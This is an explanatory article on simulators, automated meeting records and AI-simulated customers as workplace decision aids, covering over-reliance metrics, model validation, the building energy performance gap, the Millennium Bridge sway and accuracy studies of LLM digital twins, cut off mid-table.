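# Simulators as decision aids at work: do people over-rely on them and lose their own judgement?

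## What simulators and meeting records do in a decision, and what relying too much means

A simulator is a program that computes how a system would behave under chosen conditions, and people use it instead of trying those conditions on the system itself. Pilots practise engine failures in a simulator and later find out how good the practice was when they fly a real aeroplane. A factory planner, however, simulates how a second packing line would affect delivery times and takes the result as a reason to pay for the line. Offices have recently started using a similar substitute, the automated meeting record, which is a transcript, summary or list of decisions and tasks that software produces from a meeting. People who missed the meeting act on this record, and after a week or two, people who attended do too.

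Simulators and meeting records are quick and cheap to use, and simulators allow tests that would be too dangerous to run for real, such as overloading a bridge in use to learn how many lorries it can carry. The worry is that people will follow these aids even where they differ from reality, and that after some years they will no longer notice the difference. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, recounts how researchers had a similar worry about aviation and healthcare well before today's AI.

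### From assumptions to a slide

To simulate a pharmacy counter with one pharmacist, somebody has to write down rules (customers arrive at random, wait in one line and leave once they have their medicine) and supply numbers, say twelve customers an hour and an average of four minutes to serve each. The program draws a random arrival time and a random service time, moves its clock to the next event, updates the queue, and repeats this for thousands of simulated hours. Under the usual textbook assumptions about randomness, the average wait is about 16 minutes. Suppose a competitor down the road is closing, and the manager wants to know what two extra customers an hour would do. She changes the twelve to fourteen and runs the program again, and the average wait rises to about 56 minutes. Changing a model's inputs to see the predicted results before deciding is called what-if analysis.

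The jump in the average wait follows from the model's rules, though it looks like a bug. With arrival rate λ and service rate μ, the average wait is (λ/μ)/(μ − λ). The pharmacist can serve 15 people an hour, so when arrivals rise from 12 to 14 an hour, the spare capacity in the denominator shrinks from three customers an hour to one. A miscount of two customers an hour, which is easy to make, can therefore more than triple the predicted wait. The rules matter as much as the numbers. Real customers who see a long queue leave and come back later, so a model that omits this behaviour predicts a longer queue than people would join.

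The program computes correctly in all these cases, so rereading its output will not expose the problem. Validation, which means comparing the simulator's output with observations of the real system, might expose it, but only under the conditions somebody observed. A simulator's range of validity is the set of conditions under which people have shown that it matches reality. If they have shown that a model matches the counter only at twelve customers an hour, fourteen is still outside that range.

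The result then has to reach the person who makes the decision. A consultant built the model, an analyst at head office runs it, and a regional director sees a slide with the line "Second pharmacist cuts wait from 56 minutes to 1." The arithmetic is right, but the director has no way of telling that the 56 depends on a guess about where the competitor's customers will go, or that with twelve arrivals an hour the saving would be about a quarter of an hour. The consultant knows the assumptions and the analyst knows the inputs, but the director, who has the authority to hire, sees neither. So "the company trusted the simulation" can describe quite different situations, depending on which of these people knew the assumptions and inputs.

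### The kinds in use

The simplest simulator is a spreadsheet. A baker thinking about a second shop enters rent, wages, prices and expected sales, then lowers the sales by a fifth and sees the profit turn negative. Because she wrote every formula herself, the model is easy to inspect but also easy to get wrong.

The pharmacy model is a discrete-event simulation, which steps through events such as arrivals, waits and departures. Factories use the same technique to model production lines, and hospitals use it to model beds.

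An engineer choosing the thickness of a steel bracket for a conveyor motor can use a stress simulation. She divides a drawing of the bracket into thousands of small elements and applies the expected load, and the computer solves the equations of force and deformation for all the elements together. She then compares the highest computed stress with what the steel can bear. The physics is old and well tested, but there is more doubt about the load she assumed, the quality of the weld, and whether she divided the drawing finely enough.

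Other models take in live equipment data. A model of a pump receives temperature, pressure and vibration readings from the pump, adjusts itself to match them, and estimates how long a bearing will last. A maintenance planner uses the estimate to decide whether to stop the pump this weekend. A faulty sensor can mislead the planner as badly as a faulty model.

The last type is the simulated respondent, a language model prompted or trained to answer or act as a particular person or type of person would. Vendors sell these as digital twins, agentic twins or synthetic users. The name "digital twin" is confusing because engineers also use it for the pump model. The reasons for believing the two are very different, since no equation of equilibrium governs how a customer will react to a text message about her prescription.

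### Customers on demand: CVS Health and Simile

CVS Health, the American pharmacy and health insurance company, consults AI stand-ins for its customers, using technology from Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto. Simile's clients pick a population on a web page and run a study on it, and they pay more for a larger panel. According to Simile's *The Simulation Company*, clients' current uses include rehearsing earnings calls, modelling the outcome of lawsuits and testing policy changes. On 30 July 2026, Simile announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

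CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, written by Srikant Narasimhan, who heads customer experience and insights there, explains the method. Simile had an AI interviewer talk to more than 1,000 American adults for two hours each, and built one agent from each transcript. The agent stores what the person said as structured memories, retrieves the ones relevant to a question, and responds as that person might. CVS Health then calibrates its agents with its own surveys, support contacts and experiments, which it says include 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 consenting people. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026) puts the number of agents, or digital twins, at more than 100,000. Some press accounts that give the number as 400,000 seem to confuse the agents with the people.

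In one case, CVS researchers used agents to study patients who do not take their medicine. They already knew that a better experience at the pharmacy goes with better adherence, and wanted to know which parts of it matter. They had the agents weigh competing features against each other. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly ranked highest, ahead of easy refills and pickup. When the researchers questioned them further, agents representing patients who had lapsed mentioned confusing instructions and anxiety about refill timing. The company says this took hours instead of the weeks it would once have taken. The ranking is based only on the agents' answers, so CVS would need to study real patients to find out whether acting on it would make them refill more often.

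The route to a decision has the same stages as the pharmacy slide. Simile builds the agents, Narasimhan's team runs them, and leaders get the findings with a confidence score from 0 to 100% and a threshold that depends on how much risk the organisation will accept. Narasimhan told IT Brew that his team keeps control of the prompting because people who do not understand the agents could get them to say almost anything. When a result surprises the staff, he wants them to investigate it before discounting it. That is a sensible guard against throwing away good evidence, but it does less to catch a wrong result that surprises nobody, because nobody has a reason to investigate it. CVS Health's safeguard against such errors is to keep using live studies to settle high-stakes choices, and its 2026 statement adds that simulations do not replace real-world research or human judgement. This is all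 the company's own account of its practice, and its venture arm owns a stake in Simile.

Simile's head of product, Mihika Kapoor, puts the agents' accuracy at 85% to 99%, depending on the scenario and the population. Narasimhan told IT Brew it was 85% to 95%, measured against traditional research, while his paper reports agreement of "up to 95%" with findings CVS Health already had. The most clearly defined figure comes from Simile's earlier research, in which agents predicted the survey answers of the people they were modelled on about 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers the second time, her agent would match about 68% of them. None of these numbers is the probability that a decision based on the agents turns out well. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) points out that the figures are Simile's own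 and that critics doubt the premise, a dispute that only comparisons with real people can settle.

### Why a meeting record raises a similar problem

A meeting summary doesn't forecast anything, but people use it in place of a past event, just as they use a simulator in place of a possible one. For example, a project lead says that the launch could move to May if the supplier confirms, and the software lists "Launch moved to May" under decisions. A marketing manager who missed the meeting reads the summary and books advertising for May. Like the director with the slide, she sees a short result and none of the steps that produced it. The software can make mistakes when it transcribes the meeting, condenses the transcript, or sorts remarks into decisions and tasks.

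An error in a meeting record should be easier to catch than an error in a simulator's forecast, provided somebody thinks to look. People remember the meeting, and there may be a recording. A forecast can be checked only later, and only for the option somebody chose. If the factory never buys the packing line, nobody learns how it would have performed. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) similarly point out that when software recommends whether to grant a loan, the outcome of the rejected option stays unknown.

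### Over-reliance and its neighbours

Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong and one's own judgement or other available evidence would have done better. The marketing manager could have asked a colleague, so she over-relied. A new employee who follows a wrong sales forecast, with no experience of the market and nobody to ask, has been unlucky but has not over-relied. Under-reliance means rejecting an aid when it is right.

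Researchers do not all define over-reliance this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten took what it calls the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten looked at whether people who began with the right answer kept it when given wrong advice, and whether people who began with the wrong answer switched when given right advice. The remaining two examined how strongly the technology dominates its user, for better or worse. An over-reliance rate from an experiment that takes the traditional view therefore includes people who would have been wrong anyway.

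Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. The term describes how people check, so a manager can be complacent for years without a bad result. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Calling someone complacent also requires a standard for how much checking is right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies one for a flight simulation by working out the best way to divide attention and measuring how far participants fell short of it. Similarly, an office analyst who spot-checks one forecast in fifty may be checking enough if each check takes a day and errors are rare and do little harm.

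Automation bias is acting on a wrong automated prompt, or failing to act because no prompt came. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Booking the May advertising was an error of commission. If the summary had left out someone's promise to renew the insurance and the policy had then lapsed, that would have been an error of omission. Omissions are probably the worse problem with meeting records, because a missing line gives the reader nothing to doubt.

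Deskilling is a decline in what a person can do unaided after a period of working with an aid. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a plausible route in which a fluent recommendation leads people to put less effort into forming an alternative reading, and the output replaces their own analysis. That argument alone doesn't show that deskilling happens. Showing it requires testing people without the aid before and after the period of use, preferably alongside colleagues who never had it.

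People who argue publicly about these tools tend to merge three questions: whether the tool is accurate, whether people follow it when it is wrong, and whether they get worse at working without it. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. A very inaccurate simulator does little damage if everybody ignores it. An excellent stress simulation might leave a firm's engineers unable to estimate a beam by hand, even if it has not yet caused a bad decision.

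An experiment by Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, comes close to that last case. More than 400 people played an online game in which they drilled for oil on a map while software suggested where to drill. When the aid was accurate, they clicked near its suggestions. When it was inaccurate, they almost entirely ignored it after the first move. Yet when a questionnaire asked how far they accepted the aid, the median scores for good and bad aids differed by less than 5 points out of 40. Measuring only stated trust would have missed most of the difference in behaviour. The game also showed the oil yield after every click. Few jobs give feedback that fast, so a planner who waits two years to see whether the packing line paid off may not judge an aid as well as the players did.

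### The arithmetic of a yes/no decision

How often should a person overrule a simulator? For a yes/no decision there is an exact answer. Let c be the probability that the simulator is right, r_c the rate at which the person rejects it when it is right, and r_w the rate at which the person rejects it when it is wrong. She ends up correct either by keeping a right answer, which happens with probability c(1 − r_c), or by rejecting a wrong one, which happens with probability (1 − c)r_w and leaves only the right answer standing. So:

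final accuracy = c(1 − r_c) + (1 − c)r_w

Someone who always obeys scores c. Overriding helps only if the sum is greater than c, and that simplifies to

r_w / r_c > c / (1 − c)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the simulator gives for every wrong one. The better the simulator, the more selective a person has to be about when she intervenes for her interventions to do more good than harm.

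If c is 0.85 (an illustrative number, not Simile's figure, which measures something else), the threshold is 5.67. Ana rejects 67% of the simulator's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a ratio of 13.4, so she improves on it. Ben rejects 20% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. His ratio of 2 shows some insight, but it is far below the threshold, so he would do better to follow the simulator every time. If new products or a new kind of customer lower c to 0.55, the threshold drops to 1.22 and Ben improves on the simulator too.

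| Simulator right | Person | Agrees with simulator | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Ana | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| 85% | Ben | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| 55% | Ana | 67.1% | 82.4% |
| 55% | Ben | 85.5% | 58.5% |

The results in the lower half of the table are too favourable, since they assume that Ana and Ben spot errors as well in strange conditions as in familiar ones. Their own experience may fail them at the same time as the model, and they may not notice that anything has changed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical example, in which a usually reliable system makes a confident mistake on a case unlike its training data and a busy clinician accepts it. The formula also holds only for two options. With five suppliers to choose from, rejecting a wrong recommendation still leaves four, and most of them may be bad.

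Ana and Ben agree with the 85% simulator almost equally often, but their results differ by eleven points. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculate how wide this gap can get in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If an aid is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, her accuracy can be anywhere between 40% and 100%, depending on which answers she follows. If she cannot tell good answers from bad, she should expect 58%, which is worse than the 70% she would get by always following the aid. They also show that if an aid's accuracy is c, anyone who agrees with it less than 2c − 1 of the time is certain to do worse than the aid alone. For a simulator that is right 85% of the time, this means a person has to agree with it at least 70% of the time to match its accuracy.

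Counting mistakes can mislead too. In a thousand decisions with the 85% simulator, Ben accepts 120 wrong answers and rejects 85 right ones. By that count his main fault is over-reliance, and the natural advice would be to override the simulator more often. But if he does that without getting better at choosing which answers to reject, his results get worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in the way researchers interpret experiments. It separates the score people lose by following an aid too often or too seldom from the score they lose by following it on the wrong occasions. Ben's loss is mostly of the second kind. He overrides only somewhat fewer answers than Ana (115 against 143), but 85 of the answers he overrides are right, while about 100 of those she overrides are wrong.

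Better team results also do not show whether people rely on a tool too much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that the same gain in accuracy can come from accepting more correct advice or from distinguishing correct from incorrect advice more reliably, and only the latter protects people when the tool fails.

Another reason to distrust agreement as a measure of reliance is that some of it is coincidence. If Ana had already concluded that the message would annoy customers, and the simulated customers disliked it too, she did not rely on them for her answer. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only for cases where the person's own answer differs from the aid's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also classifies reliance using such disagreements, by who was right at first and whether the person switched.

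People who often agree with an AI can also be good at catching its errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI answers. On questions from the American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model produced both the highest agreement with the AI and the highest rate of recovery from its errors. Measuring agreement alone would have made those participants look the most dependent on the AI.

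A team that follows its simulator's advice nine times in ten is not necessarily over-relying on it. To find out, we need to know what the person would have decided before seeing the advice, what the tool advised, what the person then did, and what turned out to be right. Experimenters can collect all of this. In Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 of the 22 studies asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, although 20 of the 22 also used novices or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise. A company's log of accepted recommendations contains only the advice and the final decision.

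## Comparing simulations of buildings, bridges and operations with what happened

Engineers can check what a simulator predicted at the design stage against a building's energy meter readings or the measured movement of a finished bridge. They often find that the simulator was accurate about one quantity and badly wrong about another in the same structure.

### Checking the program and checking the world

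If the simulated pharmacy counter gives the same 16-minute average wait as the textbook formula, that is good evidence that the code does what its author intended. The match doesn't show whether the simulation fits the real pharmacy, because the formula and the program make the same assumptions about customers. To find that out, someone has to time real waits at the counter. Engineers usually call the first check verification and the second validation.

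Developers of building simulators can test their code on a published set of benchmark cases, ASHRAE Standard 140. *Mitigating the Building Energy Performance Gap*, a doctoral thesis by Odeh (2025), shows that a good result there guarantees little about a particular building. Students modelled a small laboratory in Lund, Sweden, in four established programs, using the same geometry, wall properties, occupancy and weather. With the heating set to 21°C, the programs predicted annual electricity use of 7,853, 8,135, 8,739 and 11,452 kWh. The meter recorded 11,235 kWh in 2023. The highest prediction, from IES-VE, was within 2% of this figure, while the other three were 22% to 30% too low. Odeh suspects that the programs differ in their default settings and in how they represent heating equipment and its controls, but lacked the comparable hourly outputs needed to prove it.

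IES-VE came closest to the laboratory's total consumption for 2023, within 2%, because overestimates in the warmer months cancelled underestimates in winter. It predicted 639 kWh for June, when the laboratory used 291, and 1,241 kWh for January, when the laboratory used 1,608. In 2024 the laboratory was used differently and its consumption rose by 63% to 18,344 kWh, which made the same prediction 38% too low.

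### Can anyone prove a simulator right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that matching observations cannot prove a model of a natural system true. They were writing about models of groundwater and of proposed nuclear waste sites, which officials wanted scientists to certify as "validated".

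Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematician can prove a theorem because it belongs to a closed system, which contains only known symbols and rules. Groundwater is an open system. A modeller needs to know how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but she has measurements from only a few boreholes, and drilling everywhere would change the rock. If her prediction fails, she often cannot tell whether her theory or one of her inputs is wrong. Even if it succeeds, a different model might have produced the same numbers, or two of her errors might have cancelled out, as the seasonal errors did in Lund.

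Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is also a logical fallacy. Oreskes and her co-authors give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding her at home revising the paper doesn't show that it is raining.

Oreskes and colleagues also object to a common way of testing models. A modeller adjusts the unknown inputs until the output fits half of the data, then tests the model on the other half. In practice the test usually goes badly and she adjusts the inputs again, so the second half becomes part of the tuning. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models years later and found that none of the five had predicted accurately. Such models typically fail because the modellers misunderstood the system or because conditions changed unexpectedly.

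The usual reply is that a model need not be true, only good enough for the decision being made, such as whether to hire a second pharmacist. On the University of Leeds teaching page *Validation And Verification*, the issue is likewise when a model is accurate enough "for the question at hand". Polhill and Edmonds (2023), in *Cognition and hypocognition*, make the point with epidemic models. The simplest ones assume that nobody catches the disease twice. Evidence of reinfection shows that this assumption is false, but the model may still help a government decide what to do next month. The philosopher Weisberg goes further in *Validating Idealized Models*, arguing that because modellers often simplify on purpose, their models should not be judged by a theory of how evidence confirms truths.

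Oreskes and her co-authors knew this reply from the hydrologist C. F. Tsang, who had proposed validating a model only for a particular process, site or range of use. They answered that the inputs stay uncertain even then, and that somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable. Tsang accepted that modellers might have to relax a standard they could not meet. This is a serious weakness when the people who set the standard also want the project approved. A fairly simple remedy is to write down the required accuracy before anyone sees the comparison. For example, a manager in Lund could have used IES-VE to estimate the 2023 electricity total to within 10%, but not to work out how much of June's demand solar panels would cover. Oreskes and her co-authors similarly say that modellers must show how closely a model matches the world and where the match ends. The two sides are closer than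 they sound, and much of their disagreement is about whether "validated" suggests more than this limited match.

### Energy use in buildings

The energy performance gap is the difference between the energy a building was predicted to use and the energy it actually uses. *Ten questions regarding buildings, occupants and the energy performance gap* (Mahdavi and Berger, 2024) summarises a review of 144 publications, some of which quantified the gap. On average, buildings used 55% more energy than predicted, with a spread of plus or minus 90 percentage points, and some used less than predicted. The median gap was 30% for homes and 14% for other buildings. The average is much higher than the medians because a few predictions were far too low, so a planner who added 55% to every prediction would overestimate the energy use of most buildings.

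Percentage errors can also make efficient buildings look worse than inefficient ones. Odeh reports a study of 158 certified buildings in South Korea in which those with the top energy rating used 2.8 times as much energy as predicted (192 kWh per square metre instead of 69). The lowest-rated group had a smaller ratio, but its predictions were off by about three times as many kilowatt-hours as those for the top-rated group.

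Some of these figures describe energy use under standard conditions and were never forecasts. Mahdavi and Berger compare an energy certificate, which assumes standard weather and occupants, to a car's official fuel consumption, which the manufacturer also measures under standard conditions. People still read the certificate as a forecast and are surprised when actual energy use differs.

*Non-Intrusive Monitoring Systems for the Refinement of Energy Analysis Models* cites research that attributes up to half of the gap between simulated and actual energy use to occupants. *IoT-Driven Building Energy Management Systems (BEMS) for Net Zero Energy Buildings* (2026), a review, lists occupant behaviour among the dominant causes in buildings designed to produce as much energy as they use. Mahdavi and Berger think the evidence is weak. In a second review, of 51 studies, 98% reported occupants as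 the main contributor, but only three studies (6%) had high-quality evidence. Those three found smaller gaps than the rest, though with so few studies that may be chance.

The effect of occupants' behaviour is hard to isolate because other causes also influence that behaviour. A cold winter raises heating demand directly, and it also changes how often people open windows. One approach is to correct the original model step by step, entering the real equipment and the real weather, and see how far it still differs from measured use. In a 2023 study reported by Odeh, Zare and colleagues did this for four flats in one Iranian block. The table gives heating gas in kWh per square metre for one season.

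| Flat | Design prediction | With measured boiler efficiency | Plus real weather | Plus residents' answers to a questionnaire | Metered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First floor | 51.3 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 137.1 | 194.2 |
| Second floor | 33.7 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 118.3 | 149.4 |
| Third floor | 33.7 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| Fourth floor | 78.3 | 139.5 | 146.5 | 176.2 | 202.8 |

The second- and third-floor flats had the same design prediction for gas use, but the second-floor flat used more than twice as much as the third-floor flat. The third-floor boiler ran at 56% efficiency, well below the catalogue figure, and accounts for 76% of that flat's gap between predicted and actual use. Residents account for about 1% of the gap on the third floor and 47% on the second.

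The 47% depends on the order in which the researchers made the corrections. If they had entered the residents' answers first, with the catalogue boiler still in the model, the second-floor prediction would have risen by about 30 kWh instead of 54, because an efficient boiler burns less gas to supply the same extra heat. The residents' share would then be about 26%. "Up to half" can therefore be right for a particular flat, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for buildings in general.

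### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers from Arup, the bridge's engineering firm, reports that up to 2,000 people were on it at once. The deck swayed sideways so much that many held on to the balustrades, though its vertical movement matched the design predictions. The bridge closed two days later. According to *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges*, the closure lasted 18 months and the repair cost $7 million.

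A person walking pushes the ground slightly left with one foot and slightly right with the other. These sideways forces are about a tenth of the vertical ones, and engineers assumed they would largely cancel in a crowd walking out of step, which is reasonable for a floor that stays still. Crowds had already made other bridges sway, including Auckland's Harbour Bridge in 1975, but few bridge engineers knew of these cases, and nobody had published a measurement of the force that designers could use.

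According to Arup, the deck began to sway slightly when some people happened to step in time with each other. Walking in time with a swaying deck is more comfortable, so more people did it. Their steps then pushed the deck at its natural frequency and in the direction it was already moving, which increased the sway and led still more people to fall into step. Eventually walking became so difficult that the forces stopped growing.

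To measure the effect, Arup sent crowds across the closed bridge. On average each person pushed sideways with a force proportional to the sideways speed of the deck, F = KV. A damper, such as the one that stops a door slamming, produces a force proportional to speed that opposes the motion. The walkers' force went with the motion, so each of them cancelled part of the bridge's own damping. If the bridge has natural damping c₀ and each person contributes an average amount σ, which is negative, then the damping with N people on the deck is c₀ + Nσ. It reaches zero at

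N = −c₀/σ

and with any more people than that, a small sway grows instead of dying away. Suppose each person cancels half a per cent of the natural damping. The critical number is then 200. The bridge could carry 150 people every day for years without anyone noticing a problem, and become unsafe on the day 210 turned up. Ingenia accordingly warns that good behaviour below the critical number is no guide to behaviour above it.

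In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argued that the sway caused people to walk in step, rather than the reverse. Videos of the opening day show people's heads and shoulders moving together, but don't show that their feet landed together. In what they call the most definitive study of such crowds, only about 20% of people walked in time with the bridge.

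Their alternative doesn't require people to coordinate. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the deck left and the other pushing it right equally hard. If the deck moves left during the step, one person's leg becomes more vertical and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The pushes no longer cancel, and the remaining force acts in the direction the deck is already moving.

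An earlier simulation, which used crowds of fixed size and walkers who fell into step easily, had predicted the critical crowd size and seemed to support the older explanation that walking in step started the sway. When Belykh and colleagues used the same model of walking but added people one at a time, as Arup had in its tests, the sway began before the walkers fell into step. The earlier simulation's correct prediction had supported the wrong cause, as Oreskes and her co-authors had warned could happen.

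The newer account also has gaps. It relies heavily on simulated walkers, and in some simulations walkers who keep their balance by a slightly different rule reduce the bridge's sway instead of increasing it. Laboratory evidence about which rule real people follow is limited. Still, the dispute matters to designers. If people falling into step were the only cause, a bridge that sways very slowly would be safe, since few people would slow down enough to match it. Belykh and colleagues consider that conclusion dangerous, and Arup's tests had found no lower limit to the frequencies at risk.

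Arup added 37 viscous dampers, among other devices, and chose the amount of damping from the force it had measured. That measurement was good enough for the repair to work, whichever explanation of the walkers' behaviour is right.

### What more data or more runs can repair

Some predictions fail because of wrong inputs, and measurement can correct most of the error. Designers of two test cells in the Lund laboratory assumed that the walls lost 1.46 and 0.53 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, but later measurements gave 1.60 and 0.91. The models also included cooling and ventilation that never ran. For the first cell, two programs predicted annual heating of 1,064 and 1,012 kWh per square metre, while the metered figure was 495. With corrected inputs, the programs predicted 434 and 383.

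Running a simulation more times helps less, but it shows which inputs to measure first. Raising the thermostat from 18°C to 24°C in IES-VE increased the laboratory's predicted electricity use by 81%, so an analyst would want to know the real setting before spending money on finer detail. She cannot find that setting by running the model. Input errors also don't necessarily average out over many buildings. *A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy* (2026) cites measurements in private offices where peak occupancy was up to 46% below the standard profile. A city planner who applies that profile to every office repeats the same error in each one.

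A missing mechanism is a different problem, because running the model more times doesn't reveal it. Arup could have run a model that didn't link walkers' sideways force to the movement of the deck a million times, with heavier and lighter crowds, and every run would have produced a steady bridge. Extra data would have helped only if someone had collected it on a moving floor or with a large enough crowd, where the mechanism operates. Even then, an engineer would have had to notice the pattern and write a new equation.

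Predictions also fail because people change their behaviour in response to the design. Residents who kept a draughty house at 18°C may keep it at 21°C once insulation makes that affordable, and readings taken before the insulation, however many, would not reveal this change. In the four Lund models, the 3°C increase alone raises predicted electricity use by 14% to 30%, depending on the program.

A forecast can have the same effect. If a model predicts many deaths without restrictions and a government therefore imposes them, nobody observes the outcome the model predicted. Data collected afterwards can help, but only if people keep reacting in the same way. People on the Millennium Bridge reacted to its movement within a step or two, and consistently enough for Arup to put the reaction into a formula. How a family responds to cheaper heat depends on its income and on next year's gas price,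 so a formula for that response may not stay accurate.

The change of use in Lund in 2024 formally counts as a wrong input, but no measurement in 2023 could have corrected it. About all a modeller can do in such a case is simulate several plausible uses and give the decision-maker the range of results.

### Close matches and live data

Simulators work best where physics governs the result and people's reactions have little effect on it. Next-day weather forecasting meets both conditions, and forecasters can also compare their predictions with the actual weather every day.

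Odeh reports a 2023 study in which Bao and Meng compared the simulated and measured electricity use of a cooling plant's chillers over about four weeks in summer. On heavily loaded days, the model predicted an average of 12.6 MWh and the chillers used 12.7. At medium load it predicted 10.1 MWh and they used 9.3, and at low load it predicted 5.9 and they used 4.9. The model would therefore estimate the electricity bill closely in a heatwave but overstate it by about a fifth on a mild day.

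A simulation can predict total energy use accurately and still be wrong about what the energy is used for. In an office building in China, also in Odeh's review, measured energy use came within 4% of the simulation, although cooling used 49% more than predicted and lighting 75% less. Someone using that model to choose new lamps would have expected savings about four times too large.

There is little public evidence for buildings, even though models that take in live equipment data, like the pump model, should be the easiest to check. When Odeh looked for a building with a digital twin to study, prominent demonstration projects in Sydney and the UK advertised advanced capabilities but gave too little access to their data for a thorough analysis. This is partly why the thesis uses a modest laboratory in Lund. The 2026 review *IoT-Driven Building Energy Management Systems (BEMS) for Net Zero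 Energy Buildings* found a similar shortage of long-term measurements, and many studies relied on simulation or short periods of monitoring.

Live models also make it easy to mistake tuning for prediction. In one Chinese residential block, the design model predicted 145 kWh per square metre, but the meter recorded 175. After researchers added data on how people occupied the building, the model gave 173. This helps explain the original error, but the researchers already knew the meter reading. A model that retunes itself every hour will nearly always agree with the last hour's readings. A fairer test is to save its forecast for next month and later check whether it was more accurate than assuming next month would be like this one.

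Live data can, however, shorten the time a model stays wrong. A model updated with readings from the Lund laboratory's meter could have started correcting itself within weeks of the change of use, while the design models would have stayed wrong all year. This doesn't help the designers of an unbuilt bridge, who have no readings to use.

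## Comparing AI-simulated customers and users with real people

In Lund, a meter showed how far the simulations were off. A meter can't check simulated customers, so researchers ask them and real people the same questions and compare the answers.

Simulated respondents differ mainly in how much their developers tell the language model about the person being simulated. The shortest descriptions are demographic, such as a 52-year-old married nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. Longer ones add the nurse's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of an interview with her. Developers usually use the same model for every respondent and change only the description.

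Researchers can score the simulated answers person by person or for the whole group, and the two scores can differ widely. If half of a firm's customers would renew a subscription and half would cancel, a simulation that is wrong about every customer still predicts the 50% renewal rate exactly.

### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

Many commercial claims go back to one study. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. Simile's 85% figure comes from this study. Other vendors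 also cite the study, including CleverX, whose *Simulation Engine* page lists it next to the words "85% accuracy".

The 85% is the rate at which agents matched people's answers, divided by the rate at which people repeated their own. In the current version of the paper, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers. Agents built from interviews matched 69.4%, a relative accuracy of 87%. Agents built from both interviews and survey answers matched 72.8%, a relative accuracy of 92%.

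Dividing an agent's accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, because an agent cannot be expected to match answers that people themselves change within two weeks. But the division also makes poor scores look good. Giving everybody the sample's most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of answers, which is a relative accuracy of 75%, without using any information about individuals. Agents built from demographics alone matched 60.4%. On a scale from the score for the most common answer to people's own consistency, the interview agents got halfway, and the agents with interviews and surveys got two-thirds of the way.

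The extra information didn't help with the economic games, where participants' choices affected what they were paid. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever information they were built from. Predicting the group's average choice for every participant gives an error of 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21. Companies mostly want to know what customers will do with their money, so they should give this result more weight than the encouraging survey results.

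The agents also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments. The typical effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic agents and 4.9 times too large with the best-informed ones, although the agents were good at predicting which experiments had larger effects. The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so someone who plans a real trial from a simulated effect that is 4.9 times too large will recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

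### Digital twins on new questions

The General Social Survey is old and much discussed, so a language model may have read a great deal about how Americans answer it. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested AI twins of real people on new studies. The team, led from Columbia University, created each twin by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the answers a person had already given to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. It then invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The researchers preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

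Accuracy in these studies is one minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the largest possible gap. If a woman answers 5 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 6, the gap is one step out of a possible six, so the twin's accuracy is 0.833.

| Source of the simulated answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
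| GPT-4.1 with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

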